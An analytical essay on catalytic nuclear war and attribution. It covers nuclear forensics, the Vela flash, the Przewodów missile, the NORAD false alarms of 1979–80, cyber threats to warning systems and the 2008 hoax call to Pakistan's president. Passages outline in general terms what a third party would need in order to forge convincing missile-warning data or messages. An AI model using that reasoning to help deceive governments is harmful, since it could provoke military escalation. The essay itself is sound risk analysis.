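*Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (National Academies, 2021) defines nuclear forensics as the analysis of nuclear materials, devices, emissions and signals to determine their origin and history. Attribution combines forensics with intelligence and police work to decide who was responsible.

An explosion's flash, ground tremor and air pressure wave show its time, place and rough power within minutes or hours. Analyzing the debris takes longer, because someone has to collect it from the ground, or fly filters through the cloud, and take it to a laboratory.

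A bomb never uses up all its fuel. The one dropped on Hiroshima held about 64 kilograms of uranium and fissioned less than one. The leftovers show chemists whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium, while the fission products and the atoms that neutrons have altered give clues to the weapon's design. Chemists can also estimate the age of plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so the ratio R of americium atoms to remaining plutonium-241 atoms gives the time since then:

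t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R) years

If there are three americium atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the plutonium is about 29 years old, which would rule out a country that began making plutonium 20 years ago. After an explosion, chemists first have to correct for the atoms that the blast destroyed or created.

All of this describes the bomb, but to name a country, investigators need something to compare it with, and governments keep the composition of their weapons secret. The United States collected debris from foreign tests in the atmosphere for decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested only underground, where much less debris escapes.

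Even a perfect match identifies only who made the material. In December 1994 Czech police in Prague seized nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium that investigators thought came from Russia. If someone had collected enough of it for a bomb, chemists would have correctly traced the debris to Russia, even if Russia had no part in the attack.

Good forensics could therefore strengthen a false accusation, especially during a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the debris would match Russian material nine times in ten if Russia were guilty, and three times in ten if someone else were, because the material could have been stolen. In peacetime, a government might put the chance of Russian guilt at 10 percent before seeing the debris. A match would raise that to 25 percent, since (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25. If the government were already in a crisis with Moscow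 and started at 50 percent, the same match would raise its estimate to 75 percent.

Forensic work is slow compared with a nuclear crisis. In 1949 an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days after the first Soviet test, but President Truman didn't announce the test until several weeks after it took place, according to *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* in The National Interest. Even when American laboratories studied their own tests, with instruments already in place, full results took months (National Research Council, 2010). The National Academies found that the process had become faster since 2010, despite recent organizational setbacks. They also think forensic evidence may be needed to prevent retaliation against the wrong country, but it can do so only if leaders are prepared to wait for it.

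### The K-129 claim

*Red Star Rogue* (2005), by the former American submariner Kenneth Sewell and the journalist Clint Richmond, claims that part of the Soviet leadership attempted a disguised attack. The Soviet missile submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific in March 1968 with all 98 men aboard, and the CIA secretly raised part of the wreck six years later. According to the book, K-129 had surfaced to fire a nuclear missile at Pearl Harbor while posing as a Chinese submarine of a similar type. In this account, the United States would then have attacked China, and the Soviet Union's two main adversaries would have weakened each other. According to The Moscow Times' review, *Deep Secrets*, the book attributes the plot to Politburo hardliners who wanted to stop a thaw with Washington.

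Jeffrey Lewis, who studies China's nuclear weapons, rebutted the claim in *Red Star Rogue*, a 2005 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. American intelligence knew in 1968 that China had no missiles for its submarine. China also had only one warhead small enough for any missile, a uranium device with a yield of about 15 kilotons, whereas Lewis recalled that Soviet submarines carried plutonium weapons in the megaton range. The size of the explosion alone would have shown that the weapon wasn't Chinese, and the fallout would have confirmed it.

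The plan would also have been extremely dangerous for Moscow. The standard American war plan in 1968 was still to strike both the Soviet Union and China. The president could leave China out, but as far as Lewis could tell, no option for striking China alone existed until the 1970s. After a nuclear attack, Washington would probably have blamed the Soviet Union first.

Historians have not accepted the story. Lewis points to a detailed critique by Gary Weir of the US Naval Historical Center, and *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, a guide to naval history, classes the book as a conspiracy theory with "no corroboration". The generally accepted wreck site is about 2,900 kilometres from Hawaii, roughly twice the range of the submarine's missiles, so the book's theory requires the sinking to have happened much closer. Nobody has established why K-129 sank, but submarines of that era could sink by accident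 in many ways.

The claim is still useful as a thought experiment because it shows how many conditions a disguised attack would have to meet. The weapon, launch platform and fallout would all have to fit the country meant to take the blame. The victim would also have to be both able and inclined to strike that country alone.

### The Vela flash

Attribution can fail even without an attack. Before dawn on 22 September 1979, an American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere in a 3,000-mile area of the South Atlantic and Indian Ocean, according to the National Security Archive (2006). A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere normally produces two flashes because the shock wave around the fireball briefly becomes opaque and blocks the light, then becomes transparent again as it cools.

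American officials at first thought the 1979 Vela event was a nuclear test. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the October 1979 findings of scientists working for the CIA, who judged the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, said he would bet two to one on a nuclear test. But the satellite that detected the signals was more than two years past its design life, seismic records showed nothing useful, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rain proved a false alarm.

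The White House then appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT. They concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, and suggested that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off a small meteoroid or piece of debris nearby. Garwin, a panel member, changed his mind and signed its report. The Naval Research Laboratory disagreed. Its analysis of underwater sound pointed to an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

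The question was also politically sensitive, because an Israeli test could have undone the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel that President Carter had brokered six months earlier. According to one participant at a 2019 conference, Ruina later said that his job had been to look for any explanation other than a nuclear one. Richard Muller, another member of the panel, replied that this did not speak for the rest of the group and called the idea of political pressure laughable. In *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, their report on the conference, Cohen and Burr concluded that no reliable public evidence settles the matter. Opinion has nevertheless moved towards the view that there was a test. In 2017 Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer re-examined the flash and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com. Most people who believe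 there was a test now suspect Israel, possibly with South African help, but neither government has ever confirmed it.

The officials who met the day after the flash mostly blamed South Africa. It was the nearest plausible country, and two years earlier a Soviet satellite had found what looked like a nuclear test site there. Carter was more careful, listing the possibilities in his diary as "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". John Despres, then the CIA's senior officer for proliferation, told the 2019 conference that the first report had overrated South Africa's role, because the country probably lacked the enriched uranium for such a test. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thought it had enough for a test but no complete bomb. If the Israeli explanation is right, the government's first guess at the main culprit was wrong, even though nobody had tried to mislead it.

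Vela is a poor guide to a bomb in a city, where there would be tonnes of debris and thousands of witnesses. It is more relevant to an explosion at sea, for example against a group of warships, where collecting evidence depends on getting aircraft there quickly. In 1979 the US Air Force took several days to send them, which John Deutch, then a senior official at the Energy Department, later called "chillingly bad". Because no Americans had died, Washington did not have to respond and could leave the question open for decades.

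### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two workers at a grain drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine. Russia was firing one of its largest barrages of the war at Ukrainian cities that day, so many people assumed the missile was Russian. An American news agency, citing an intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later retracted the story. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called it a Russian attack. The Polish government summoned the Russian ambassador and raised the readiness of some military units. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

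The accusation lasted less than a day. Within hours, President Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, judging by its trajectory. On 16 November, Poland and the head of NATO said there was no sign of a deliberate attack and that Ukrainian air defences had probably fired the missile (*Poland, NATO find no evidence of intentional Russian missile attack*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2022).

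The trajectory was probably the decisive early evidence. A NATO aircraft flying over Poland tracked the missile, according to a military official who spoke to CNN. Investigators also found fragments of an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile, but they couldn't tell from these who had fired it because both Russia and Ukraine use the S-300. Polish experts later cited the missile's range as further evidence, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023). It could fly no more than 90 kilometres, while Belarus was 150 kilometres away and Russian territory was also out of reach.

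Other details took longer to settle. Two days after the strike, Gasyna (2022), a scholar of Polish culture following the press coverage, still described two missiles. Poland's justice minister did not announce an "unequivocal" finding that the missile was Ukrainian until September 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Says Missile That Killed 2 in 2022 Was Ukrainian* (2023). Polish prosecutors eventually suspended the investigation because they were waiting for help that Ukraine had not given, as Amru reported in *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*.

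Przewodów is encouraging because leaders waited for the evidence even though they had a strong suspect in the middle of a war. But it was an unusually easy case. The missile crossed some of the most closely watched airspace in the world, it carried a small conventional warhead, and nobody had tried to disguise its origin. Biden could cite the missile's trajectory as evidence, but a smuggled bomb would not have one.

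### Ayson's argument

Robert Ayson, a strategic studies scholar in New Zealand, applied the old idea of catalytic war to terrorism in a 2010 article, "After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack: Envisaging Catalytic Effects". He argued it was "just possible" for a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, to start a chain of events that ended in a massive exchange between nuclear states, though he called parts of his own scenario far-fetched. He also included wars the terrorists never intended, which would not be catalytic in the stricter sense.

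Ayson's main example is a terrorist nuclear bombing in the United States. If American officials doubted that a group could have acted alone, they would look for a state behind it. They would quickly think of North Korea and Pakistan, but they might not rule out Russia or China, and if relations were already bad they might assume the worst. In another version, Washington puts its nuclear forces on higher alert as a precaution, and Moscow or Beijing takes this as preparation for an attack and is tempted to strike first. Ayson admits that a first strike would probably still bring devastating retaliation.

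The American response could also create a new quarrel with Russia or China. Washington might attack the group or its sponsors near one of those countries, whose government might then feel threatened. Washington might also ask Russia or China to cooperate and take a lukewarm answer as a sign of guilt.

Each step is conceivable, but the argument needs several of them to go wrong in succession. A single explosion in a port also would not force a quick response, because no other warheads would be on their way. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, usually with at least half at sea, and each can carry dozens of warheads. Destroying New York would leave almost all of that force intact, so a president could wait a month for laboratory results and lose very little ability to retaliate.

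The September 2001 attacks are the closest real test. American officials suspected al-Qaeda within hours, and the United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks. The United States raised the alert level of its forces on the first day, much as Ayson imagined, and Russia called off a military exercise in response to avoid any misunderstanding. Relations between the two countries were fairly good at the time, so this is weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

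A nuclear bomb would kill far more people and create much stronger political pressure. Ian Kearns of the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, predicted in *The threat of nuclear terrorism* (2010) that the United States would be under "enormous pressure" to use force against anyone connected with the attack. Leaders would also fear a second bomb. That fear would justify closing ports and searching for accomplices, but a nuclear strike on Russia would not help find a bomb already hidden in another American city.

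Hayes reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a state would be "highly irrational" to try a disguised nuclear strike when other nuclear states could retaliate against it. He thinks a terrorist bomb on its own would be more likely to lead to a conventional war. But he worries about a bomb that goes off when nuclear rivals are already on high alert and close to fighting, because their controls on using the weapons would already be looser. He thinks it possible, but less likely, that the shock would make the rivals stand down and hunt for the culprits together.

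The reassuring argument is weakest for countries with small arsenals. Suppose a nuclear bomb destroyed the Pakistani army's headquarters at Rawalpindi while Indian troops were massing on the border. Pakistan's surviving commanders might expect an attack on their remaining weapons next, and they could not count on submarines to preserve a second strike. They might decide that they had to use those weapons before anyone had collected any debris for analysis.

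## False attack data in missile warning systems

A third party without a nuclear bomb could instead use false data to try to convince a government that missiles are on their way. This would leave no debris to analyze, and a government that expects warheads within half an hour can't wait for laboratory results. But a real missile attack should show up on several kinds of sensor in a particular order, and people in different places compare the results. The false data would have to stay consistent with that pattern across all the sensors until the government launched.

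No third party is publicly known to have tried to feed false attack data into a missile warning system. The closest precedents are two accidents at NORAD, in November 1979 and June 1980, that sent American command posts false warnings of Soviet attacks.

### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the system worked at the time. The equipment has since changed, but a warning still passes through the same five stages: sensors, data processing, command posts, conference calls and the president.

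Satellites usually give the first sign of a launch. The system compares the heat they detect with recordings of earlier launches, so a false signal would have to resemble a launch. Many harmless things in the atmosphere and on the ground do, and a system that ignored them all might miss a real missile. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack, so the crews were used to doubting an isolated signal.

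Radar crews should then find missiles at the expected time and place, but a radar can also be wrong. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning and reported the incident to Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

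Computers then combine the data from different sensors. To be believed, a false picture created at this stage would have to match the sensor data, and in 1980 several groups of officers could compare the two. Satellites and the main radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also sent its analysis to the other three. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays of any submarine missile attack. Data from the other radars, including those that would track intercontinental missiles, went only to NORAD, so the other posts had less to check its analysis against.

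Today, data from the different sensors first comes together at the Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center in Colorado. Its staff pass the data on and do not decide what it means, according to Willoughby's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*.

Officers in the command posts judge whether the warning data make sense as an attack. To convince them, false data would have to look the same in every post and resemble something a real enemy might do. If the data showed two missiles at first and 200 a few seconds later, or a different attack in each post, the officers would probably suspect a fault.

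American officers assessed possible attacks in conference calls, which had three levels in 1980. Duty officers held a missile display conference to discuss any unusual signal. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers, who could take early steps to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one. To be believed at the higher levels, a false warning would also have to fit what intelligence agencies knew about, for example, Soviet submarines and troops.

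The president would need to believe that the enemy had a reason to attack. This would be the hardest thing for a third party to arrange on an ordinary day, but a serious crisis would supply the reason. If the false data showed intercontinental missiles, the deception would also have to provoke a real launch within about half an hour of the supposed one, before the warheads failed to arrive.

### The test attack of November 1979

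On 9 November 1979 the screens at all four command posts showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to a National Security Archive release. NORAD's display included more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning display, and NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that it was false.

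NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives a similar account. But Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had the official reports but also a reason to reassure the president.

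Brown wrote that officers in Nebraska and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment. Both times are much shorter than an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight, but either would use up half or more of the warning time for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

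Robert Gates, then on Brzezinski's staff, later wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three o'clock one morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account links this story to the November alarm. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, in his history of nuclear accidents, puts that alarm at about 8:50 a.m. Colorado time, so Gates may have been describing a different alarm.

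NORAD's investigators never fully explained the failure, which newspapers attributed to someone loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that they couldn't replicate it exactly and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Brown had already told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had eliminated any chance of a repeat. Test data entered the system as real twice more within four months of the failure, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). A computer at a new radar processed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and a wrongly set switch at a ground station in Australia let test data through the next day. Officers caught both errors immediately, and NORAD had told everyone about the second test 72 hours in advance.

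The November alarm is the closest thing to a test of forged warning data, since the scenario behind it was designed to look like a Soviet attack. It led to a threat assessment conference but went no further, because the false data had entered the system after the sensors. Officers could still check the sensors, which showed no attack.

Sagan thinks the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a serious confrontation. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the test scenario had run that night, the sensors would have shown real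 missiles.

A false warning in one country can also alarm its rival. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American alert or only read about it. When reporters later asked whether such an alert could set off a Soviet one, an American defence official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

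### The faulty chip of June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had detected nothing, according to Hart and Goldwater. Within about two minutes, the officer on duty ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines so they could escape if the attack was real. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

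Four minutes after the order to start engines, the same display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles twelve minutes after the first false reading and, a little later, 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and, ten minutes later, a threat assessment conference, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began.

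Much the same thing happened three days later, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Screens showed 2,000 missiles at the Strategic Air Command, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the backup centre. Bomber crews started their engines again. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, records that NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

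The fault was in a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of these zeros at random with the digit 2. NORAD's officers didn't see the errors because their own display got its data by another route and they couldn't see what their computers were sending out. However, stray 2s would not produce the 6 missiles on the Pentagon's screen, or the 9,000 that the backup centre had briefly seen on 28 May.

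Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they had realized within minutes in 1980 that the data was wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks. A third party forging an attack would probably try to make the numbers plausible and the screens consistent. The sensors would still show no missiles unless the third party had also caused them to give false readings.

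Hart and Goldwater's report concluded that the United States had been nowhere near a nuclear war and that officers had to be able to get bomber crews ready early. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, treated the false warnings as more serious and said they had nearly caused an international crisis. Neither report had evidence of how the Soviet Union saw the alert.

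*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction on a blog about Russia's nuclear forces, is more critical of the officers. They could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but still gave weight to a display of random numbers. Everyone on the 3 June call seems to have thought the data was false, yet the Pentagon moved to a higher-level conference. Hart and Goldwater accepted that this was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The reconstruction argues that this explanation is too generous, because NORAD had already said repeatedly that it had detected no attack.

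The senators worried instead that an enemy might hide a real attack behind stray data. Officers searching for the source of the errors might react too slowly to real missiles. Distrust of a warning system makes it harder for a third party to provoke a war with false data, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to attack by surprise. Any safeguard against a third party therefore has to leave officers willing to believe a true warning.

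NORAD changed the line-testing messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings and gave its officers a display of what their computers were sending. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data, in most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. This check would also help against forgery, because a forger who altered only the processed data probably couldn't get the bomber crews sent to their aircraft.

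### What a second sensor is worth

The arithmetic used earlier for bomb debris also works for sensors. The odds of an attack after a report are

odds after = odds before × L

where L is how many times likelier the report would be during an attack than at another time. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that L is 1,000 for one sensor. On an ordinary day, an officer might think there was a one in a million chance that an attack was under way. If the sensor reports an attack, the probability rises to about 0.1 percent. If a second, independent sensor with the same L also reports one, it rises to about 50 percent.

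In a crisis, the officer might start by putting the probability of an attack at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. A single report would then raise the odds to about 10 to 1, or 91 percent. A crisis could therefore increase the odds by a larger factor than a third party's false sensor report would.

A second sensor that detects nothing also provides valuable evidence. Suppose it would detect 99 out of 100 real attacks and almost never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing after the first report, the estimated probability of a real attack during a crisis falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had this kind of evidence, and they would have needed it much more in a crisis.

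The possibility of a forger weakens agreement between sensors. Let f be the chance, when there is no attack, that somebody is feeding false data to both sensors at that moment. If each sensor gives an accidental false alarm one time in 1,000, the chance that both report an attack when there isn't one is

f + (1 − f) × (1/1,000)²

Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance f that a third party has faked both reports is one in 100,000, ten times the chance of two accidental false alarms at once. Two matching reports would then raise the probability of an attack to only about 8 percent, instead of the 50 percent it would reach if faking were ruled out.

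A third party would be more likely to act in a crisis, so the chance of a successful forgery should rise then as well. If an officer thought that a successful forgery and a real attack each had a 1 percent chance, two matching reports would raise the probability of a real attack to only about 50 percent. An officer who had never considered forgery would put that probability above 99.9 percent. Adding sensors wouldn't help if the forger could deceive those too, because the odds of a real attack can't rise above the ratio of its initial chance to that of a successful forgery.

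The main difficulty is that nobody knows f, the likelihood that an attack warning is forged. It depends on whether anyone wants to start such a war and has the skill to deceive the sensors, which warning displays don't show. A forger could fool leaders who set f too low, while leaders who set it too high might dismiss a real attack. Leaders with a secure second-strike force can avoid both mistakes by waiting.

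Shared software creates a similar problem even when nobody forges data. In June 1980 three command posts received false warnings, but one faulty component produced them all, so three warnings were no stronger evidence than one. Suppose that two sensors each falsely report an attack one time in 1,000, and that the program processing their data wrongly shows both reporting an attack one time in 10,000. On an ordinary day, two reports would then raise the probability of an attack to about 1 percent, compared with 50 percent if the reports were independent. If the program failed as often as each sensor, the second report would add almost nothing.

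Dual phenomenology makes the sensors independent, but they can lose that independence when their data reaches a common computer. After the June alarms, NORAD switched to its backup computer, which had entirely different hardware and software. This is a sound way to find a fault, but it can't help if both computers receive false data.

Modern systems also share software widely. Air Force Materiel Command describes a display program of about three million lines of code that some 50 users around the world needed for missile warning information. A single program is cheaper to maintain, and its users can discuss the same picture, but matching screens are little evidence that the picture is right. An AI system that combined data from several sensors would raise the same problem.

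### Studies of hacking

Most public studies of cyberattacks on warning systems reason from the vulnerabilities of computers in general. Jason Fritz's 2009 paper *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control*, written for an international commission on disarmament, is one of the few that deal directly with catalytic war. Fritz argued, as Johnson later did, that terrorists might find hacking easier than getting a bomb. He used only open sources, which can reveal weaknesses in similar networks but not whether an outsider could reach a particular warning computer. He couldn't measure how difficult the hacking would be, so his comparison is a guess.

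In a broader 2018 study, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, judged that attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems were relatively likely and becoming more so, and warned that false information could lead to a launch. They also pointed out that even without producing a false attack, an intrusion could do harm by making leaders doubt their own systems. Their claim about attempts is plausible because intelligence services try to get into most important military networks. The public evidence doesn't show whether an attempt could put a convincing false attack on a warning screen.

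Andrew Futter, a British political scientist, distinguishes hacking meant to cause a nuclear launch from hacking meant to prevent one. He expects terrorists to be more interested in causing a launch, while states would usually prefer to disable an enemy's weapons. But an attempt to disable weapons could also make the target government think an attack was about to begin, and the government might not be able to tell whether the hackers it found meant to cause a launch or prevent one.

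In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that the main problem is complexity. Commanders want systems with more functions and more connections, and each addition makes it harder to find mistakes or keep intruders out. He also warns that one side could misread an intrusion into systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. His argument is a good reason to prefer simple warning systems, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that somebody will break into one.

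The best public results from cybersecurity tests come from other military equipment. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. The report didn't name the systems, and a warning network with dedicated lines and constant staffing could be much harder to attack. However, many officials in charge of the tested weapons had also believed their systems were secure.

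Even people with access to secret information know only a limited amount about other countries' systems. In 2013 a senator asked Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. Kehler said he didn't know. He was more confident about the American system, which his staff could inspect. A third party needs to deceive only one of the two countries, so the weaker system matters more.

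Tests of AI systems' hacking ability have improved the evidence on what attackers can do, but they don't involve real warning networks. Estimates of f will remain largely guesswork until a government publishes the results of testing such a network.

### The strike on the Armavir radar

A third party can also physically damage a warning system. On 23 May 2024 drones hit an early warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and commercial satellite images showed damage to one of its two radar buildings. Ukrainian media attributed the attack to Ukraine's military intelligence service. A few days later a drone flew more than 1,500 kilometres to attack another warning radar, near Orsk.

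American officials told *The Washington Post* that they had raised concerns with Ukraine that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under threat. They said the radars had played no part in the war. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to watch Ukrainian military activity. The Armavir radar faces south and southwest, and which side is right about it may depend on how well it could detect high-flying missiles over Ukraine.

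Russia's published nuclear doctrine already listed an attack on sites essential to its nuclear response as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. The doctrine did not oblige Russia to do so, and Russia made no visible move towards nuclear use. The damage was also limited. The Armavir radar faces the Middle East and the Mediterranean, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, which other radars cover.

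When Ukraine damaged part of Russia's warning system with drones, it was openly fighting Russia and had no apparent wish to start a war between Russia and the United States, so this wasn't an attempt at catalytic war. But it showed that a state without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear power's warning system using drones, which are far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. Such damage matters more in Russia than in the United States because Russia has fewer warning satellites to fall back on.

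A broken radar can't show that no missiles are coming. In the crisis example, if the second sensor were lost, the estimated probability of an attack would stay at 91 percent instead of falling to 9. The loss might itself look like preparation for an attack, especially if nobody knew who had caused it. When Russian early-warning radars were attacked in May 2024, the obvious culprit was Ukraine, which was already at war with Russia and had no nuclear weapons.

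## Forged messages and false news that reach leaders

A third party could also try to change what a government believes about its rival, instead of feeding false signals to its warning sensors. A forged threat, an invented news story or a fabricated video can persuade leaders that war is coming, and they may then alert their forces, move troops or consider striking first. A forgery also gives leaders someone to blame, because it appears to come from the rival.

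The closest real case took place over one weekend in 2008, and the caller apparently needed only a telephone.

### The call to President Zardari

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed more than 170 people. Late on 28 November, while fighting continued at the Taj Mahal hotel, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately acted against the people behind the attack.

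The president's staff were supposed to handle such calls by writing down the number and the message, consulting the foreign ministry, involving the high commission (the equivalent of an embassy) and then calling back. Dawn reported that senior staff skipped all these steps because of the tension over Mumbai and put the caller through.

Pakistan's government then behaved as if war might be hours away. Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani was advised to return from Lahore at once, and the air force chief's plane flew to Delhi to collect the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi. On Saturday morning fighter jets patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi with live ammunition. That afternoon security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. According to RFE/RL, a diplomat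 who knew about the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true.

Pakistani officials also called Washington, Beijing and the Gulf states. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, doubted the story because Indian officials had been telling her that they wanted to calm things down. But when she tried to reach Mukherjee, he didn't answer, and she began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When she got through, according to *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon 2012), a study based on interviews with American officials, Mukherjee denied having called Zardari and asked whether he would be in Calcutta if he were preparing for war. By late Saturday evening, about a day after the call to Zardari, the alarm had begun to subside.

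The hoax was exposed because somebody asked Mukherjee, the supposed caller, whether he had made the call. Asking works well against a forged threat, because a government that really wanted to frighten its rival would have little reason to deny the threat a few hours later. Mukherjee's denial was therefore good evidence that the call was false. A denial would be much less useful against forged evidence of a secret plan, because a government planning a surprise attack would deny that too.

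Dawn's account of the alert mentions fighter patrols and possible troop movements but no movement of nuclear weapons. India didn't mobilize in response. Its foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, told the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising", according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The call therefore led Pakistan to take military precautions but didn't start a cycle in which each side reacted to the other's preparations.

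One former White House official told Nayak and Krepon that the call "risked having all spin out of control", but most American officials considered the Mumbai crisis as a whole less dangerous than the India–Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–2002. Nayak and Krepon conclude that American diplomacy worked largely because India's leaders didn't want to risk an open-ended war, and that a future Indian government might be more willing to risk one.

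### Who made the call

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a British-born militant in a Pakistani prison for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Unnamed investigators told the newspaper that he had used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card and wanted to increase tension between India and Pakistan. They said he had also called Pakistan's army chief and tried to reach Rice, whose staff blocked the call.

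If the investigators were right, Sheikh had tried to deceive both sides. Before calling Zardari, he had called Mukherjee's office and claimed to be the president of Pakistan. Staff in Delhi followed their procedure. The operator said the minister would call back, and officials began to check the caller's identity, so the trick failed. It worked in Islamabad, where staff reportedly did not follow their procedure.

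The Indian check might also explain why the two countries disagreed about the telephone number. Dawn reported that Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that staff had verified the call and that the display showed an official number at the Indian foreign ministry. India said that none of the ministry's numbers had been used and suggested that somebody had manipulated the caller ID. According to the investigators, Indian officials really did call from the ministry, to check on the supposed president.

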